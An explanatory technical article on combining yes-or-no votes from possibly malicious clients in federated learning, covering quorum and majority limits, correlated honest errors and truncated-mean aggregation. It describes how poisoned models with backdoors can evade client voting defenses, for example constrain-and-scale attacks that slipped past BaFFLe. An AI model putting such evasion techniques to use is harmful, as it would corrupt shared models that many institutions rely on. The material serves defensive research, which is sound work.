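# Robust aggregation of binary votes from possibly malicious clients in distributed learning

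## What clients vote on, and how votes go wrong

Distributed learning means training one machine-learning model on many machines. In federated learning, its best-known form, the machines belong to different owners who do not want to hand over their data, such as hospitals with scans or phone users with the text they type. Each participant is called a client. A central server coordinates the training without seeing the data. In some of these systems, clients also send the server yes-or-no votes, which it must combine into one decision even though some clients may lie and others may be mistaken.

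### A round of training, and how to poison it

Training proceeds in rounds, and Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, describe a typical one. The server picks n clients at random and sends them the current shared model G. Client number i trains G further on its own data, which gives a local model Lᵢ, and sends that back. The server then averages the changes and adds them to the old model:

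G_new = G + δ · (1/n) · Σ (Lᵢ − G)

Here δ is a learning rate that the server sets. With δ = 1, the new shared model is the average of the local models. Many systems give more weight to clients with more data, but Rieger and colleagues weight all clients equally so that no client can gain influence by overstating the size of its dataset.

The average is easy to corrupt because the server receives parameters but cannot see the training that produced them. Manipulating a model during training is called poisoning. Some attackers only want to make the shared model perform worse. Others plant a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally except on inputs with a feature the attacker chose. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) tested a backdoor that made an image classifier label cars in front of a striped background as birds. One malicious client can plant such a backdoor in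 a single round by submitting an update large enough to override the average. Only the attacker knows which inputs trigger the backdoor, so a defender cannot test for it directly.

A server with good test data of its own could at least look for side effects, but it rarely has such data. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *FLShield* that a dataset the server collects may not represent its clients' varied data, and that asking clients for their data would defeat the purpose of federated learning. The server can still look for local models that lie far from the rest. But honest models also lie far apart when the clients' data differ, and a careful attacker keeps its model close to the others. Systems that use secure aggregation rule out even this inspection, because the server sees only the combined update.

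Clients hold suitable data, so several proposed defenses let them judge the models. Most of these defenses are still at the research stage. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen federated learning platforms, eleven of which offer no security guarantee against poisoning.

### Three kinds of vote

An item is one question that the clients vote on. The simplest design has one item per round, which asks whether the new shared model is clean. In BaFFLe, a defense built this way, the server sends the newly averaged model to a group of clients, ten in the experiments. Each client tests it on private data and answers 1 for "poisoned" or 0 for "clean". If five clients answer 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, three of them suspect an attack, and the server discards the new model if three votes are enough to meet its threshold. The design is compatible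 with secure aggregation, since nobody needs to look at an individual client's model. However, the server cannot remove only the poisoned contribution, so it loses the whole round. Kabir and colleagues note that an attacker who poisons every round could stall the training.

CrowdGuard moves the vote to before the averaging. Every client receives all the local models of the round and returns a vote vector, a list with one answer per model, where 1 stands for "benign" and 0 for "suspicious". A client that answers 1, 1, 0, 1 on four models wants to keep all but the third. The server drops the models that fail and averages the others. Carney, Dagher and colleagues (2025), in *FIDELIS*, use the same kind of pass-or-fail list in a system without a server, where the clients publish their lists on a blockchain and a model needs more than 50% of the votes. (The coding differs between systems: a 1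 counts against the model in BaFFLe and for it in CrowdGuard. The words "accept" and "reject" are safer.)

Clients can also train a model by voting. The gradient of a model contains one number per parameter, which gives the direction and rate at which the model's error changes when that parameter goes up. In signSGD, which Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues analyzed in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018), each client computes a gradient on its own data and sends only the signs. Suppose a model has three parameters, and three clients send (+, −, −), (+, +, −) and (−, −, −). The majority is (+, −, −). A plus means that raising the parameter raises the error, so the first parameter goes down by a small fixed step and the other two go up. Each client sends one bit per parameter instead of the usual 32, but it votes on every parameter in the model, and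 there can be millions.

The correct answer also depends on what clients vote on. For a submitted model, it is whether somebody manipulated the model. For a parameter, it is the sign of the true gradient, which is the gradient a client would compute from all the honest data together.

### Malice and honest error

A malicious client, also called a Byzantine client, may vote however it likes and may coordinate with others. When clients vote on models, it can vote for a poisoned model or against a clean one. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) calls the second tactic bad-mouthing, in which colluding clients reject a rival institution's valid work to ruin its reputation and push it out of the group that decides.

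Honest clients also cast wrong votes. In CrowdGuard, a client may vote against a clean model that falls slightly above a statistical threshold for outliers, or vote for a backdoored one because the backdoor leaves no visible trace on that client's data.

When a client rejects model 7, the model may be poisoned, the client's test may have wrongly flagged a clean model, or the client may be lying about a clean model. The server receives the same bit in all three cases. To tell them apart, it would have to know whether model 7 is poisoned, which is what the vote was meant to determine. The server cannot check the client's work either, because the verdict depends on private data. Abed and colleagues observe of two earlier systems that other participants can read the recorded vote but cannot verify the evidence for it. Rieger and colleagues run the test inside a secure enclave, a protected area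 of the client's processor whose code outsiders can verify, but a malicious client can still feed false data to the correct code. Any information about who is lying must therefore come from comparing different clients' votes on the same item or the same client's votes on many items.

### Why honest clients err together

Honest mistakes would do limited damage if they were rare and independent. Uneven data, meaning datasets that differ systematically between clients, can violate both conditions. The literature calls such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). In the most extreme experiments of Rieger and colleagues, each client holds pictures of a single class. A model trained only on ships may well look odd to a client that has only cats, even though nobody tampered with it.

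The effect can be large. In *TRIP-Shapley* (2025), a filter for suspiciously inaccurate models flagged 62.1% of the models it checked when data was uneven and there was no attack. The filter was automatic, with its threshold set at zero, and the paper does not quantify how many honest models it wrongly replaced, so the figure points to a risk but is a poor estimate of how often clients misvote.

In one experiment, Andreina and colleagues tuned poisoned models to evade the defense. At least five of the ten voting clients recognized most of these models, but that means up to five honest clients voted wrongly on the same model.

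Clients often make mistakes on the same items because the mistakes have common causes. If few clients hold pictures of cars, all the others can overlook a backdoor that concerns cars. If one hospital treats unusual patients, many other hospitals may find its model suspicious. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that two evaluators agreed 82% of the time on whether a client's update improves the shared model. Two evaluators that each err 15% of the time, independently, would agree in only 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases. Jia and colleagues put the correlation between the errors at about 0.22, where 0 means independence and 1 means that the evaluators always err together. They name difficult test samples, shared software, random noise and collusion as possible causes. Their evaluators all drew on one public benchmark, so the correlation could be quite different among clients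 that judge with private data.

When clients vote on parameters, the majority can be wrong even if every client reports its own data faithfully. Bernstein and colleagues give an example in which a gradient is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. They use it to describe noise within one client's data, but the same arithmetic applies to uneven data across clients. Suppose nine clients have a gradient of −1 and the tenth has a gradient of 50. The average is (50 − 9)/10 = 4.1, so the correct sign is plus, but nine of the ten clients vote minus. Adding more clients in the same proportions does not change the result.

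### What the malicious clients know

How much harm a malicious client can do depends on what it knows when it votes and on whether it has accomplices. The weakest kind is blind, meaning that it must choose its attack before seeing its gradient. Bernstein and colleagues let such a client multiply its gradient by any numbers it chooses in advance, so it can flip all its signs or randomize them. A blind client that flips its signs only reverses the votes an honest client in its place would have cast. If honest clients are right 90% of the time, it is wrong 90% of the time and accidentally helps the other 10%.

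The attack in *XFED* (2026) belongs one step higher. It assumes attackers that do not communicate and have only what is on their own device: their training data, training code and the sequence of shared models received from the server. Such a client can plan its attack, but it cannot know what the other attackers are doing.

Colluding clients pool their knowledge. Rieger and colleagues assume a single attacker who fully controls all the malicious clients and knows every algorithm that the server and the clients run. When clients vote on submitted models, the malicious clients together know the right answer for every model, because they made the poisoned ones (assuming that nobody else poisons models), while honest clients have to guess.

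The strongest attackers see everything. In *SignSGD* (2022), a Byzantine client knows the other clients' gradients and may coordinate with its accomplices. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (Mengoli, Moll and colleagues, 2025) assumes that attackers also know the true gradient, so they never help by accident. A client that can read all honest votes before casting its own also knows which items are close enough for it to change the result.

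Chen and colleagues doubt that this last attacker is realistic, because an attacker that needs the honest updates must wait for the slowest honest client and then risks missing the deadline for its own. Abed and colleagues add that a system can keep an attacker from seeing every update by showing each participant only a few. Still, a rule that withstands an attacker who sees every update also withstands weaker ones, so the strongest attacker is the natural case for a guarantee.

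### Error rates and a running example

Let α be the fraction of voting clients that are malicious, and let ε be the probability that an honest client answers an item wrongly, so that honest accuracy is p = 1 − ε. Using a single ε is a simplification, because uneven data makes error rates vary widely across clients and items. Andreina et al. and Rieger et al. both assume an honest majority, α < 1/2, among the clients taking part in each round.

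Wrongful acceptance means that the server accepts a poisoned model, and wrongful rejection means that it rejects a clean one. Rieger and colleagues count a poisoned model as a "positive", so their true-positive rate is the share of poisoned models that the server rejects, and their true-negative rate is the share of clean models that it accepts. Andreina and colleagues report the complements of these rates. Their false-negative rate is the rate of wrongful acceptance, and their false-positive rate is the rate of wrongful rejection. Accepting a single poisoned model can be enough to plant a backdoor. Rejecting a clean model loses the contribution of its client's data, and the loss is permanent if the server then expels the client.

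The default experiment in *CrowdGuard* serves as a running example. Twenty clients take part in a round, and nine of them are malicious, so α = 9/20 = 0.45. Each malicious client submits one poisoned model, and each of the eleven honest clients submits one clean model. All twenty clients then vote on all twenty models, so the server receives twenty vote vectors with twenty votes each. If the server accepts exactly one poisoned model, its true-positive rate is 8/9, or 88.9%. If it rejects exactly one clean model, its true-negative rate is 10/11, or 90.9%.

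An α of 0.45 is a stress test. Chen and colleagues consider malicious shares of 20% to 50% unrealistic for large networks of phones and similar devices. They calculate that an attacker must control 71 of 100 clients to get at least four malicious ones among ten selected at random in 99% of rounds. *CrowdGuard*, by contrast, is designed for a small number of institutions that all take part, where a few dishonest members make up a large share.

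If the honest clients make no mistakes and every malicious client votes against the truth on every item, the votes look like this:

| | On each of the 11 clean models | On each of the 9 poisoned models |
|---|---|---|
| 11 honest clients | accept | reject |
| 9 malicious clients | reject | accept |
| Count | 11 to 9 for accepting | 11 to 9 for rejecting |

When all eleven honest clients vote correctly, the correct answer wins every item 11 to 9, so one mistake among them produces a tie. Even with an error rate of ε = 0.1, they make an average of 11 × 0.1 = 1.1 mistakes on each poisoned model.

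## Majority vote and quorum: how honest mistakes use up the margin

The simplest way to combine votes is to count them. Under item-by-item majority, the server considers each item separately and follows the vote of more than half of the clients. If the item is a model, the server rejects it only if more than half of the clients vote to reject it, so it accepts a model when the vote is tied.

A quorum rule generalizes majority vote. The server fixes a number q and rejects a model if at least q clients vote against it. With 20 clients, majority means q = 11. A lower quorum catches more poisoned models, but it lets a smaller group of malicious clients block a clean one. BaFFLe, the defense in which ten clients vote on each new shared model, uses a quorum. Andreina and colleagues work out where to set it.

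### Finding a workable quorum

Suppose n clients vote and n_M of them are malicious. If honest clients never erred, only the malicious clients would vote against a clean model, so the quorum q would have to be larger than n_M. Only the n − n_M honest clients would vote against a poisoned model, so q could be no larger than n − n_M. With nine malicious clients out of 20, q could be 10 or 11.

Honest mistakes narrow this range from both ends. On a clean model, the honest clients who err join the malicious ones in voting to reject. On a poisoned model, they join the malicious ones in voting to accept. If each honest client errs with probability ε = 1 − p on either kind of model, a quorum works on average when

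n_M + ε(n − n_M) < q ≤ p(n − n_M).

With nine malicious clients out of 20 and p = 0.95, the left side is 9 + 0.55 = 9.55 and the right side is 10.45, so q can only be 10, the one whole number between them.

For a workable q to exist at all, the left side must be smaller than the right. Dividing by n and writing α for the malicious share gives

α + (1 − α)(1 − p) < (1 − α)p.

The left side equals 1 − (1 − α)p, so the condition becomes 2(1 − α)p > 1, or

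α < 1 − 1/(2p).

| Honest accuracy p | Malicious share must be below | Most malicious clients among 20 | Among 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9 | 99 |
| 0.95 | 47.4% | 9 | 94 |
| 0.9 | 44.4% | 8 | 88 |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 7 | 74 |

Near p = 1, each percentage point of honest error lowers the tolerable malicious share by about half a point, and the reduction per point grows as accuracy falls. Tolerating a malicious share of 45% requires p > 1/1.1, which is an honest error rate below 9.1%.

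Mengoli and colleagues reach the same limit for votes on gradient signs when the attackers are all-knowing and collude. They show that such attackers do the most harm by always voting against the truth.

*BaFFLe* uses the symbol ρ in two ways. Its derivation introduces ρ as the fraction of honest clients who judge wrongly, but the inequalities that follow only make sense if ρ is the fraction who judge correctly. In the experimental section, ρ is again the fraction who judge wrongly. The inequalities above correspond to the paper's formulas but use p throughout.

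Two of the paper's recommendations are also doubtful. Andreina and colleagues suggest setting q to the top of the range, p(n − n_M), which is the average number of correct votes against a poisoned model, so the actual number will fall below q roughly half the time. When honest clients err equally often on clean and poisoned models, the workable range is centered on n/2, so if any quorum works on average, half the votes will too, contrary to the paper's argument that a simple majority cannot work when data is uneven.

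A quorum far from half is useful when honest clients make one kind of mistake more often. Let f be the probability that an honest client rejects a clean model and m the probability that it accepts a poisoned one. The same steps then give

α/(1 − α) < 1 − f − m.

Suppose ten honest clients never reject a clean model but overlook half of the poisoned ones (f = 0, m = 0.5). If the server doesn't need to tolerate liars, it can set q = 1, and a poisoned model passes only if all ten clients overlook it, which happens 0.1% of the time. Protecting clean models from three liars requires q = 4, and a poisoned model then passes 17% of the time even if nobody lies. Ren, Yan and Mo (2018) study this trade-off for sensor networks in *Binary Hypothesis Testing With Byzantine Sensors*. They note that designing for more compromised sensors is likely to make the system perform worse when there is no attack,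 although in some settings the same detector is best with or without an attack.

### Why no other way of counting does better

At the limit, a clean model and a poisoned model receive the same number of rejections on average. Suppose 75 of 200 clients are malicious and each honest client votes correctly with probability p = 0.8. A clean model then gets 75 rejections from malicious clients and an average of 125 × 0.2 = 25 mistaken ones from honest clients, for a total of 100. A poisoned model also averages 125 × 0.8 = 100 rejections, all from honest clients.

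Equal averages alone do not prove that the server cannot tell a clean model from a poisoned one, since the vote counts could still have different distributions. The argument becomes exact if each client is malicious with probability α, independently of the others. At the limit, each client then rejects a clean model with probability α + (1 − α)(1 − p) = 1/2 and a poisoned one with probability (1 − α)p = 1/2. In both cases the votes are a series of fair coin flips, so the server cannot use them to distinguish the two models, whatever rule it applies.

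Beyond the limit, if malicious clients always voted against the truth, clean models would receive more rejections than poisoned ones. A server that knew this could reverse the majority decision. The attackers can prevent this by sometimes voting correctly. With α = 0.45 and p = 0.8, they need to vote correctly about 13% of the time to give both kinds of model an even split.

This limit is a case of a more general result in statistics. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, consider data in which a fraction α comes from an arbitrary source. Contamination can make two hypotheses indistinguishable if the total variation distance between their distributions for one honest observation is at most α/(1 − α). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to any event. For a single honest vote it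 is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the condition becomes α ≥ 1 − 1/(2p). To do better, the server needs information besides the vote count on one item, such as the same clients' votes on other items.

The closest engineering problem predates federated learning. Many cheap sensors each send one bit to a fusion center, which uses the bits to decide, for example, whether conditions in a factory are hazardous. *The Internet of Things* (2018) describes a quorum rule from this literature in which the center declares one hypothesis if at least K* sensors report it, provided that fewer than half the sensors are malicious. Ren and colleagues compare the share of compromised sensors that makes the bits useless to the center with the breakdown point in robust statistics, the fraction of bad data that makes an estimate worthless.

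That literature often gives the blinding share as exactly one half, whatever the sensors' accuracy. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, prove this for compromised sensors that do not know the truth. Each one makes its own observation, with the same error rate as an honest sensor, and then flips the result with some probability. Flipping a wrong observation makes the report correct. If all compromised sensors always flip, the center learns nothing once they make up half the network, but with fewer of them the reports still lean toward the truth.

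The gap between the two results therefore comes from whether the attackers know the truth. With an accuracy of 80%, attackers who have to guess need half of the votes, while attackers who know need 37.5%. Kailkhura and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an attacker to know the true state. When clients vote on models, however, the malicious clients know which models they poisoned, so the 37.5% figure applies.

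### From averages to single decisions

If the server stays below the limit, the majority will be correct on average, but the server decides on each model separately, and the majority can still be wrong on any one of them. In the running example, a single mistake among the eleven honest clients turns an 11 to 9 vote into a 10 to 10 tie, and under majority voting the server accepts the poisoned model on a tie. Rieger and colleagues make the same point about plain majority voting with 49% malicious clients.

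At p = 0.95, the malicious share of 45% is below the limit of 47.4%. But there is still a 43% chance (1 − 0.95¹¹) that at least one of the eleven honest clients misjudges a given poisoned model, and one mistake is enough for the server to accept it. The attacker submits nine poisoned models in this round. If mistakes on different models are independent, the chance that the server rejects all nine is only 0.6%, so it almost always accepts at least one.

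If the quorum is lowered from 11 to 10, a tied vote rejects the model. A poisoned model then passes only if at least two honest clients make a mistake, which happens 10% of the time. But a single honest mistake is now enough to reject a clean model, so the server rejects 43% of clean models. With a quorum of 9, the malicious clients could reject every model by themselves, and with a quorum of 12, the eleven honest clients could not reject any model by themselves.

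Reducing the number of malicious clients helps much more. Replacing a malicious client with an honest one adds one vote against a poisoned model, so the vote can tolerate one more honest mistake. The next table shows the chance that a poisoned model passes a majority vote of 20 clients if honest clients err independently.

| Malicious clients | Honest mistakes needed to let the model in | Chance at ε = 5% | Chance at ε = 10% |
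|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 43% | 69% |
| 8 | 2 | 12% | 34% |
| 7 | 3 | 2.5% | 13% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.4% | 4% |

More voters also help, provided that the malicious share is below the limit. With 90 malicious and 110 honest clients, a poisoned model needs ten honest mistakes. At ε = 5% the honest clients make 5.5 on average, and they make ten or more only 4.9% of the time. (The general bound of Mengoli and colleagues on the failure of a single vote is safe but loose here. It gives 80% for 20 clients and 25% for 200.)

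When every malicious client submits a model, this improvement does not reduce the number of poisoned models accepted. If each of 90 poisoned models has a 4.9% chance of acceptance, the vote accepts about four, the same number as with 20 clients. However, they make up only about 4% of the accepted models being averaged, instead of 28%.

When the malicious share is above the limit, adding voters makes a poisoned model more likely to pass. At ε = 10% and a malicious share of 45%, it passes 69% of the time with 20 clients and about 85% of the time with 2,000, because more than half of the votes are expected to be wrong and a larger vote reflects that majority more reliably.

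Close to the limit, a small error in estimating α can greatly change the number of voters a server needs. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) prove in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* that a slightly larger contaminated share can greatly increase the number of samples a test needs. A test designed for a slightly smaller share than the real one can fail completely. Their examples use data with three possible values, so the theorems do not directly apply to yes-or-no votes, but majority voting is similarly sensitive. To keep the chance of accepting a poisoned model at 5% when ε = 5%, a server needs about 200 voters at α = 45%, about 500 at 46% and about 6,000 at 47%.

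Unlike a quorum derived from n_M, majority voting does not require the server to know α. Chen, Gao and Ren analyze a test that amounts to majority voting when votes have equal error rates on clean and poisoned models. They prove that the test's error probability falls exponentially with the number of voters if α < p − 1/2, a condition somewhat stricter than the limit. With 200 voters, p = 0.95 and α = 0.3, the combined probability of the two kinds of error is below 0.05%.

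### When honest clients err together

All these probabilities assume that honest clients err independently, and uneven data makes that unlikely. As an illustration, take the correlation of 0.22 that Jia and colleagues estimated between two evaluators' errors. Suppose that some models are harder to judge than others, so that the honest error rate varies from model to model but still averages 5%. If it follows a beta distribution (a standard choice for a rate that varies between 0 and 1) with the right spread, a poisoned model passes a majority vote this often at α = 45%:

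| Voting clients | Independent errors | Errors with correlation 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43% | 24% |
| 200 | 4.9% | 18% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 17% |

With 20 clients, correlation between honest clients' mistakes lowers the failure rate. A single mistake is enough for the server to accept the model, and when mistakes cluster, there are more models on which no honest client errs. With 200 clients, correlation more than triples the failure rate, and adding clients beyond that hardly changes it. For about 17% of the models, the error rate among honest clients is above the 9.1% that the server can tolerate, and polling more clients of the same kind only brings the observed error rate closer to the true one.

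The limit 1 − 1/(2p) does not account for correlation, because the average number of correct votes is the same with and without it. To apply the limit safely, the server has to set p to honest clients' accuracy on the hardest models it may face. The attacker partly controls which models those are, since it can try many backdoors and submit the one it expects honest clients to miss.

### BaFFLe's experiments

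Andreina and colleagues tested their quorum rule on two image datasets. They divided CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients, and FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, among 3,550. The data was unevenly distributed across clients. In each round, ten randomly chosen clients trained the model and ten randomly chosen clients voted on the result.

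A voting client measures how often the new model misclassifies each class of its private images. It compares the change in these error rates since the previous model with the changes between earlier accepted models, and votes to reject the new model if the latest change is an outlier. In the main experiments, the shared model was already accurate, and a single malicious client submitted an oversized poisoned update in three of the rounds. The researchers repeated each experiment five times. To make the test harder, they gave the voters no images that trigger the backdoor.

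With q = 5 and a history of about 20 earlier models, the voters missed none of the attacks. They wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of the clean models on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST. Voting removed most of the false alarms on CIFAR-10, where the server wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of the clean models when it ran the same test alone on its own data.

The vote may have removed fewer mistakes than it would have if the voters had erred independently. In one setting, the server held 1% of the data, about as much as a single client, and wrongly rejected 13.6% of clean models. If ten clients each erred that often and independently, five or more would err together on only 0.6% of clean models. The actual rate was 2.9%. This is consistent with clients making the same mistakes, but the evidence is weak because the rate varied so much between runs.

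The length of the history is a clearer example of a common cause of error, because all the clients run the same test with the same setting, and a bad setting makes them all fail together. With only ten earlier models for comparison, the clients missed every attack on FEMNIST. With 30, they missed between 20% and 60% of the attacks on CIFAR-10, depending on how the data was divided.

Andreina and colleagues also varied the quorum from 3 to 9. On FEMNIST, the change made no difference because all the clients recognized the attack. On CIFAR-10, the rate of missed attacks fell sharply toward zero once the quorum was 7 or lower, and false alarms increased slightly at the lowest values. They recommend a quorum between 5 and 7.

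These experiments test how well honest clients judge models. The malicious client attacks by submitting a poisoned update, and Andreina and colleagues describe no experiment in which voters lie. Their results still allow a rough estimate of how many liars it would take to defeat the vote. If a quorum of 7 catches nearly all poisoned models, those models nearly always receive at least seven rejections. If a quorum of 5 spares nearly all clean models, those rarely receive more than four. Each liar who replaces an honest voter can remove one rejection from a poisoned model and add one to a clean model. With one liar, a poisoned model could receive as few as six rejections and a clean model as many as five, so a quorum of 6 still separates them. With two liars, a poisoned model could receive five and a clean model six, so no quorum is certain to work.

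Andreina and colleagues estimate that BaFFLe could tolerate three malicious voters out of ten. Up to half of the honest voters overlooked poisoned models tuned to pass the test on the attacker's own data. Their estimate requires that the honest voters who notice the attack outnumber the n_M malicious ones, so 0.5 × (10 − n_M) > n_M, which gives n_M < 3.33.

This estimate includes honest clients who overlook a poisoned model but omits those who reject a clean one. If honest clients reject 13.6% of clean models, as the server did with a similar amount of data, the formula for unequal errors gives α/(1 − α) < 1 − 0.136 − 0.5. The malicious share must then be below 26.7%, which allows two malicious voters out of ten, but the quorum would have to be 4, below the recommended range. At q = 5, eight honest voters who each have a 50% chance of noticing the backdoor would fall short of the quorum 64%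 of the time.

### A backdoor that passed the vote

BaFFLe failed when Rieger and colleagues later tested it against a stronger attack. The malicious clients used constrain-and-scale, which adds a penalty during training for differing from a normal model. The resulting shared model produced the attacker's chosen output on 80% of the inputs that contained the trigger. This figure does not measure how often attacks got past the voters. In the same setting, CrowdGuard correctly identified every model as poisoned or clean.

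Rieger and colleagues blame the test that BaFFLe's clients run, which uses only the model's final predictions. An attacker will always try to keep those normal on ordinary images. CrowdGuard's clients also examine the layers before the final one, where a backdoor is harder to hide. If Rieger and colleagues are right, the problem was how the clients judged the model, not how their votes were counted. When nearly all honest clients see nothing suspicious, p is close to zero for that model, and no quorum can reject it without also rejecting most clean models.

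The explanation is plausible but not fully established, because Rieger and colleagues do not report the votes or the quorum. If four honest clients had noticed the backdoor and the quorum had been 5, a lower quorum might have stopped it. Rieger and colleagues also used a less mature shared model than the one in BaFFLe's main experiments. They started at round 100 and gave BaFFLe 30 attack-free rounds to build its history. Andreina and colleagues trained for 10,000 clean rounds in their main experiments, and in a separate test of early training they waited until round 530 to turn on the defense.

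### Stalling the training

Training can stall even when a quorum works perfectly. Kabir and colleagues warn that an attacker who poisons every round can make BaFFLe discard them all, and Rieger and colleagues raise the same objection.

This problem gets worse the more often the server selects malicious clients. If it draws ten contributors at random from 100 clients, five of whom are malicious, 42% of rounds include at least one malicious contributor. That share rises to 67% with ten malicious clients and 90% with 20. If every malicious contributor submits a poisoned update and the voters always detect it, the server loses all of those rounds, and training with ten malicious clients would take about three times as many rounds as with none.

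Malicious voters can also block clean models by lying, which Andreina and colleagues call a denial-of-service attack. This is harder when the server draws new voters each round. With 20 malicious clients out of 100 and q = 5, five or more of the ten voters are malicious in only 2.5% of rounds, although false alarms from honest voters make blocking somewhat easier.

False rejections can still be the more damaging lie if most models are clean. Kailkhura and colleagues calculate how compromised sensors that do not know the center's quorum can make as many individual reports as possible wrong. If we apply their result to votes on models, where honest votes are 90% accurate and there are more than nine clean models for every poisoned one, the best strategy is to turn acceptances into rejections and leave existing rejections alone. An honest rejection is then more often a false alarm than a correct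 warning, so changing it to an acceptance would usually help the server.

In BaFFLe's defense, a rejected round leaves the previous shared model in place, so the attacker delays training but does not insert a backdoor. Andreina and colleagues aim only to detect an attack so that the honest participants can react. It is less clear how they can react, because secure aggregation hides which client was malicious. The server therefore cannot exclude that client, which can try again whenever the server selects it.

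Rieger and colleagues mention a server that repeats the training with a subset of clients until it no longer detects a backdoor. With one malicious client among ten, for example, the server could form two groups of five and keep the result of the clean one. But each average then covers fewer clients and reveals more about each of them, which weakens the privacy that secure aggregation is meant to provide. The method also needs groups with no malicious members, which become rare as the share of malicious clients rises.

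In the running example, all 20 institutions take part in every round and nine of them submit poisoned models, so correct votes on the averaged model would reject it every time. The server therefore has to let clients vote on each local model separately, as CrowdGuard does, and it then needs the right result in 20 close votes per round instead of one.

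## Discarding extreme votes when honest errors are correlated

The correlation between honest clients' errors is usually unknown, but the server can use the rule that performs best in the worst case. That rule discards some votes from each side and follows one of the remaining votes at random.

### What correlation does to a majority

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees*, a paper on groups of AI agents, gives a formula for how much the share of correct votes varies. With N voters of accuracy p and an average correlation ρ between them, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) puts the variance at

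p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

As N grows, the variance shrinks toward zero if ρ = 0, but it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ if ρ is positive. N correlated voters give the same variance as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. At 0.22, the correlation that Jia and colleagues estimated between two evaluators, no number of voters is equivalent to more than about 4.5 independent ones.

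How often the majority is wrong depends on more than the variance. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that shared causes of error leave a failure rate that no number of voters can remove, but only if those causes can push the voters' accuracy below one half. Suppose all 20 clients are honest and each misjudges 10% of the poisoned models, which makes an average of two mistakes per model. If all 20 always err together, the majority is wrong on 10% of the models, as often as a single client. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same limit for perfectly correlated language models. The majority does worse if the mistakes come in groups of exactly ten, because the vote then ties on 20% of the models and a tie lets the model in. No pattern does more damage, because a majority's error rate is at most twice the average voter's, according to the textbook *Machine Learning.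 The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025).

If each client is wrong 10% of the time, a server that follows one randomly chosen client is also wrong 10% of the time, however the clients' errors are correlated. *A Random Dictator Is All You Need* (2023) proves that, with enough honest and equally accurate voters whose correlations are unknown, this is the unique best rule by three standard measures of worst-case performance. The proof doesn't cover malicious clients, and if a fifth of the clients are malicious, the server will follow one of them a fifth of the time.

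### The truncated mean

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) allows k of the n clients to be malicious. The malicious clients know the truth and all honest votes, and they collude. The honest clients are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in any way.

Guo and Kong judge a rule by its regret, which is its expected loss minus that of an ideal benchmark. The benchmark is given the honest votes, without the malicious ones, and how the honest errors are correlated. Loss alone would not distinguish good rules from bad ones, because every rule fails if the honest votes are uninformative. The best rule has the smallest regret under the worst combination of correlation and malicious strategy.

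The loss depends on what the server outputs. Suppose it outputs a number between 0 (reject) and 1 (accept), and the loss is the absolute distance from the correct answer. The best rule is then the k-truncated mean, which drops the k lowest and k highest votes and averages the rest. For x accept votes, the result is

(x − k)/(n − 2k), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

With n = 20, k = 4 and x = 11, the server drops four accept votes and four reject votes. Seven of the remaining twelve are accept votes, so the output is 7/12, or about 0.58. If the server must answer yes or no, the best rule is to pick one of those twelve votes at random and follow it, which means accepting the model with that probability.

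To see why this works, suppose that honest clients err 10% of the time on clean and poisoned models alike, and that half of the models are poisoned. The 16 honest clients then make 1.6 mistakes per model on average. If e of them mistakenly accept a poisoned model and the four malicious clients also accept it, it has 4 + e accept votes. After the server drops four votes from each side, e of the remaining twelve are wrong, so it accepts the model with probability e/12. Over many models this averages 1.6/12 = 13.3%, whether the mistakes are scattered or clumped. (If e is above 12, the server accepts for certain, which only lowers the average.)

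No rule can guarantee less than 13.3%, because the votes could follow this pattern:

| Model | How often | Honest accept votes | Malicious accept votes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.7% | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Clean | 13.3% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Poisoned | 86.7% | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Poisoned | 13.3% | 12 | 4 | 16 |

The server always receives a total of either 4 or 16. Its best rule is to accept at 16 and reject at 4, which is wrong 13.3% of the time. The benchmark uses only the honest votes, whose possible totals of 16, 4, 0 and 12 are all different, so it is never wrong and the server's regret is the full 13.3%.

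### How many malicious clients the rule withstands

In general, the honest clients make ε(n − k) mistakes on average, and n − 2k votes remain after trimming. Dividing one by the other and writing α for the malicious share k/n gives

regret = ε(1 − α)/(1 − 2α).

For a given share of malicious clients, the regret does not depend on the total number of clients. With 200 clients, 40 of them malicious, it is still 13.3%, because the honest mistakes can come in groups ten times as large. At ε = 10%, the regret is 10% without malicious clients, 17.5% when 30% of clients are malicious, and 30% when 40% are.

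Guo and Kong prove that the rule is optimal up to a certain share of malicious clients. When half of the models are poisoned and honest clients err equally often on poisoned and clean models, this limit equals the one for majority voting, 1 − 1/(2p). At that limit, the regret is exactly 50%, the same as if the server ignored the votes and always gave the same answer. Beyond the limit, always giving the same answer is the best rule.

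The bound is much tighter when poisoned models are rare, and it falls to zero when 10% of models are poisoned and honest clients are 90% accurate. In that case, a model that one honest client rejects is as likely to be clean as poisoned, and a server that accepts every model is wrong only 10% of the time. This result assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If accepting a poisoned model is nine times as bad as rejecting a clean one, the calculation is the same as in the balanced case.

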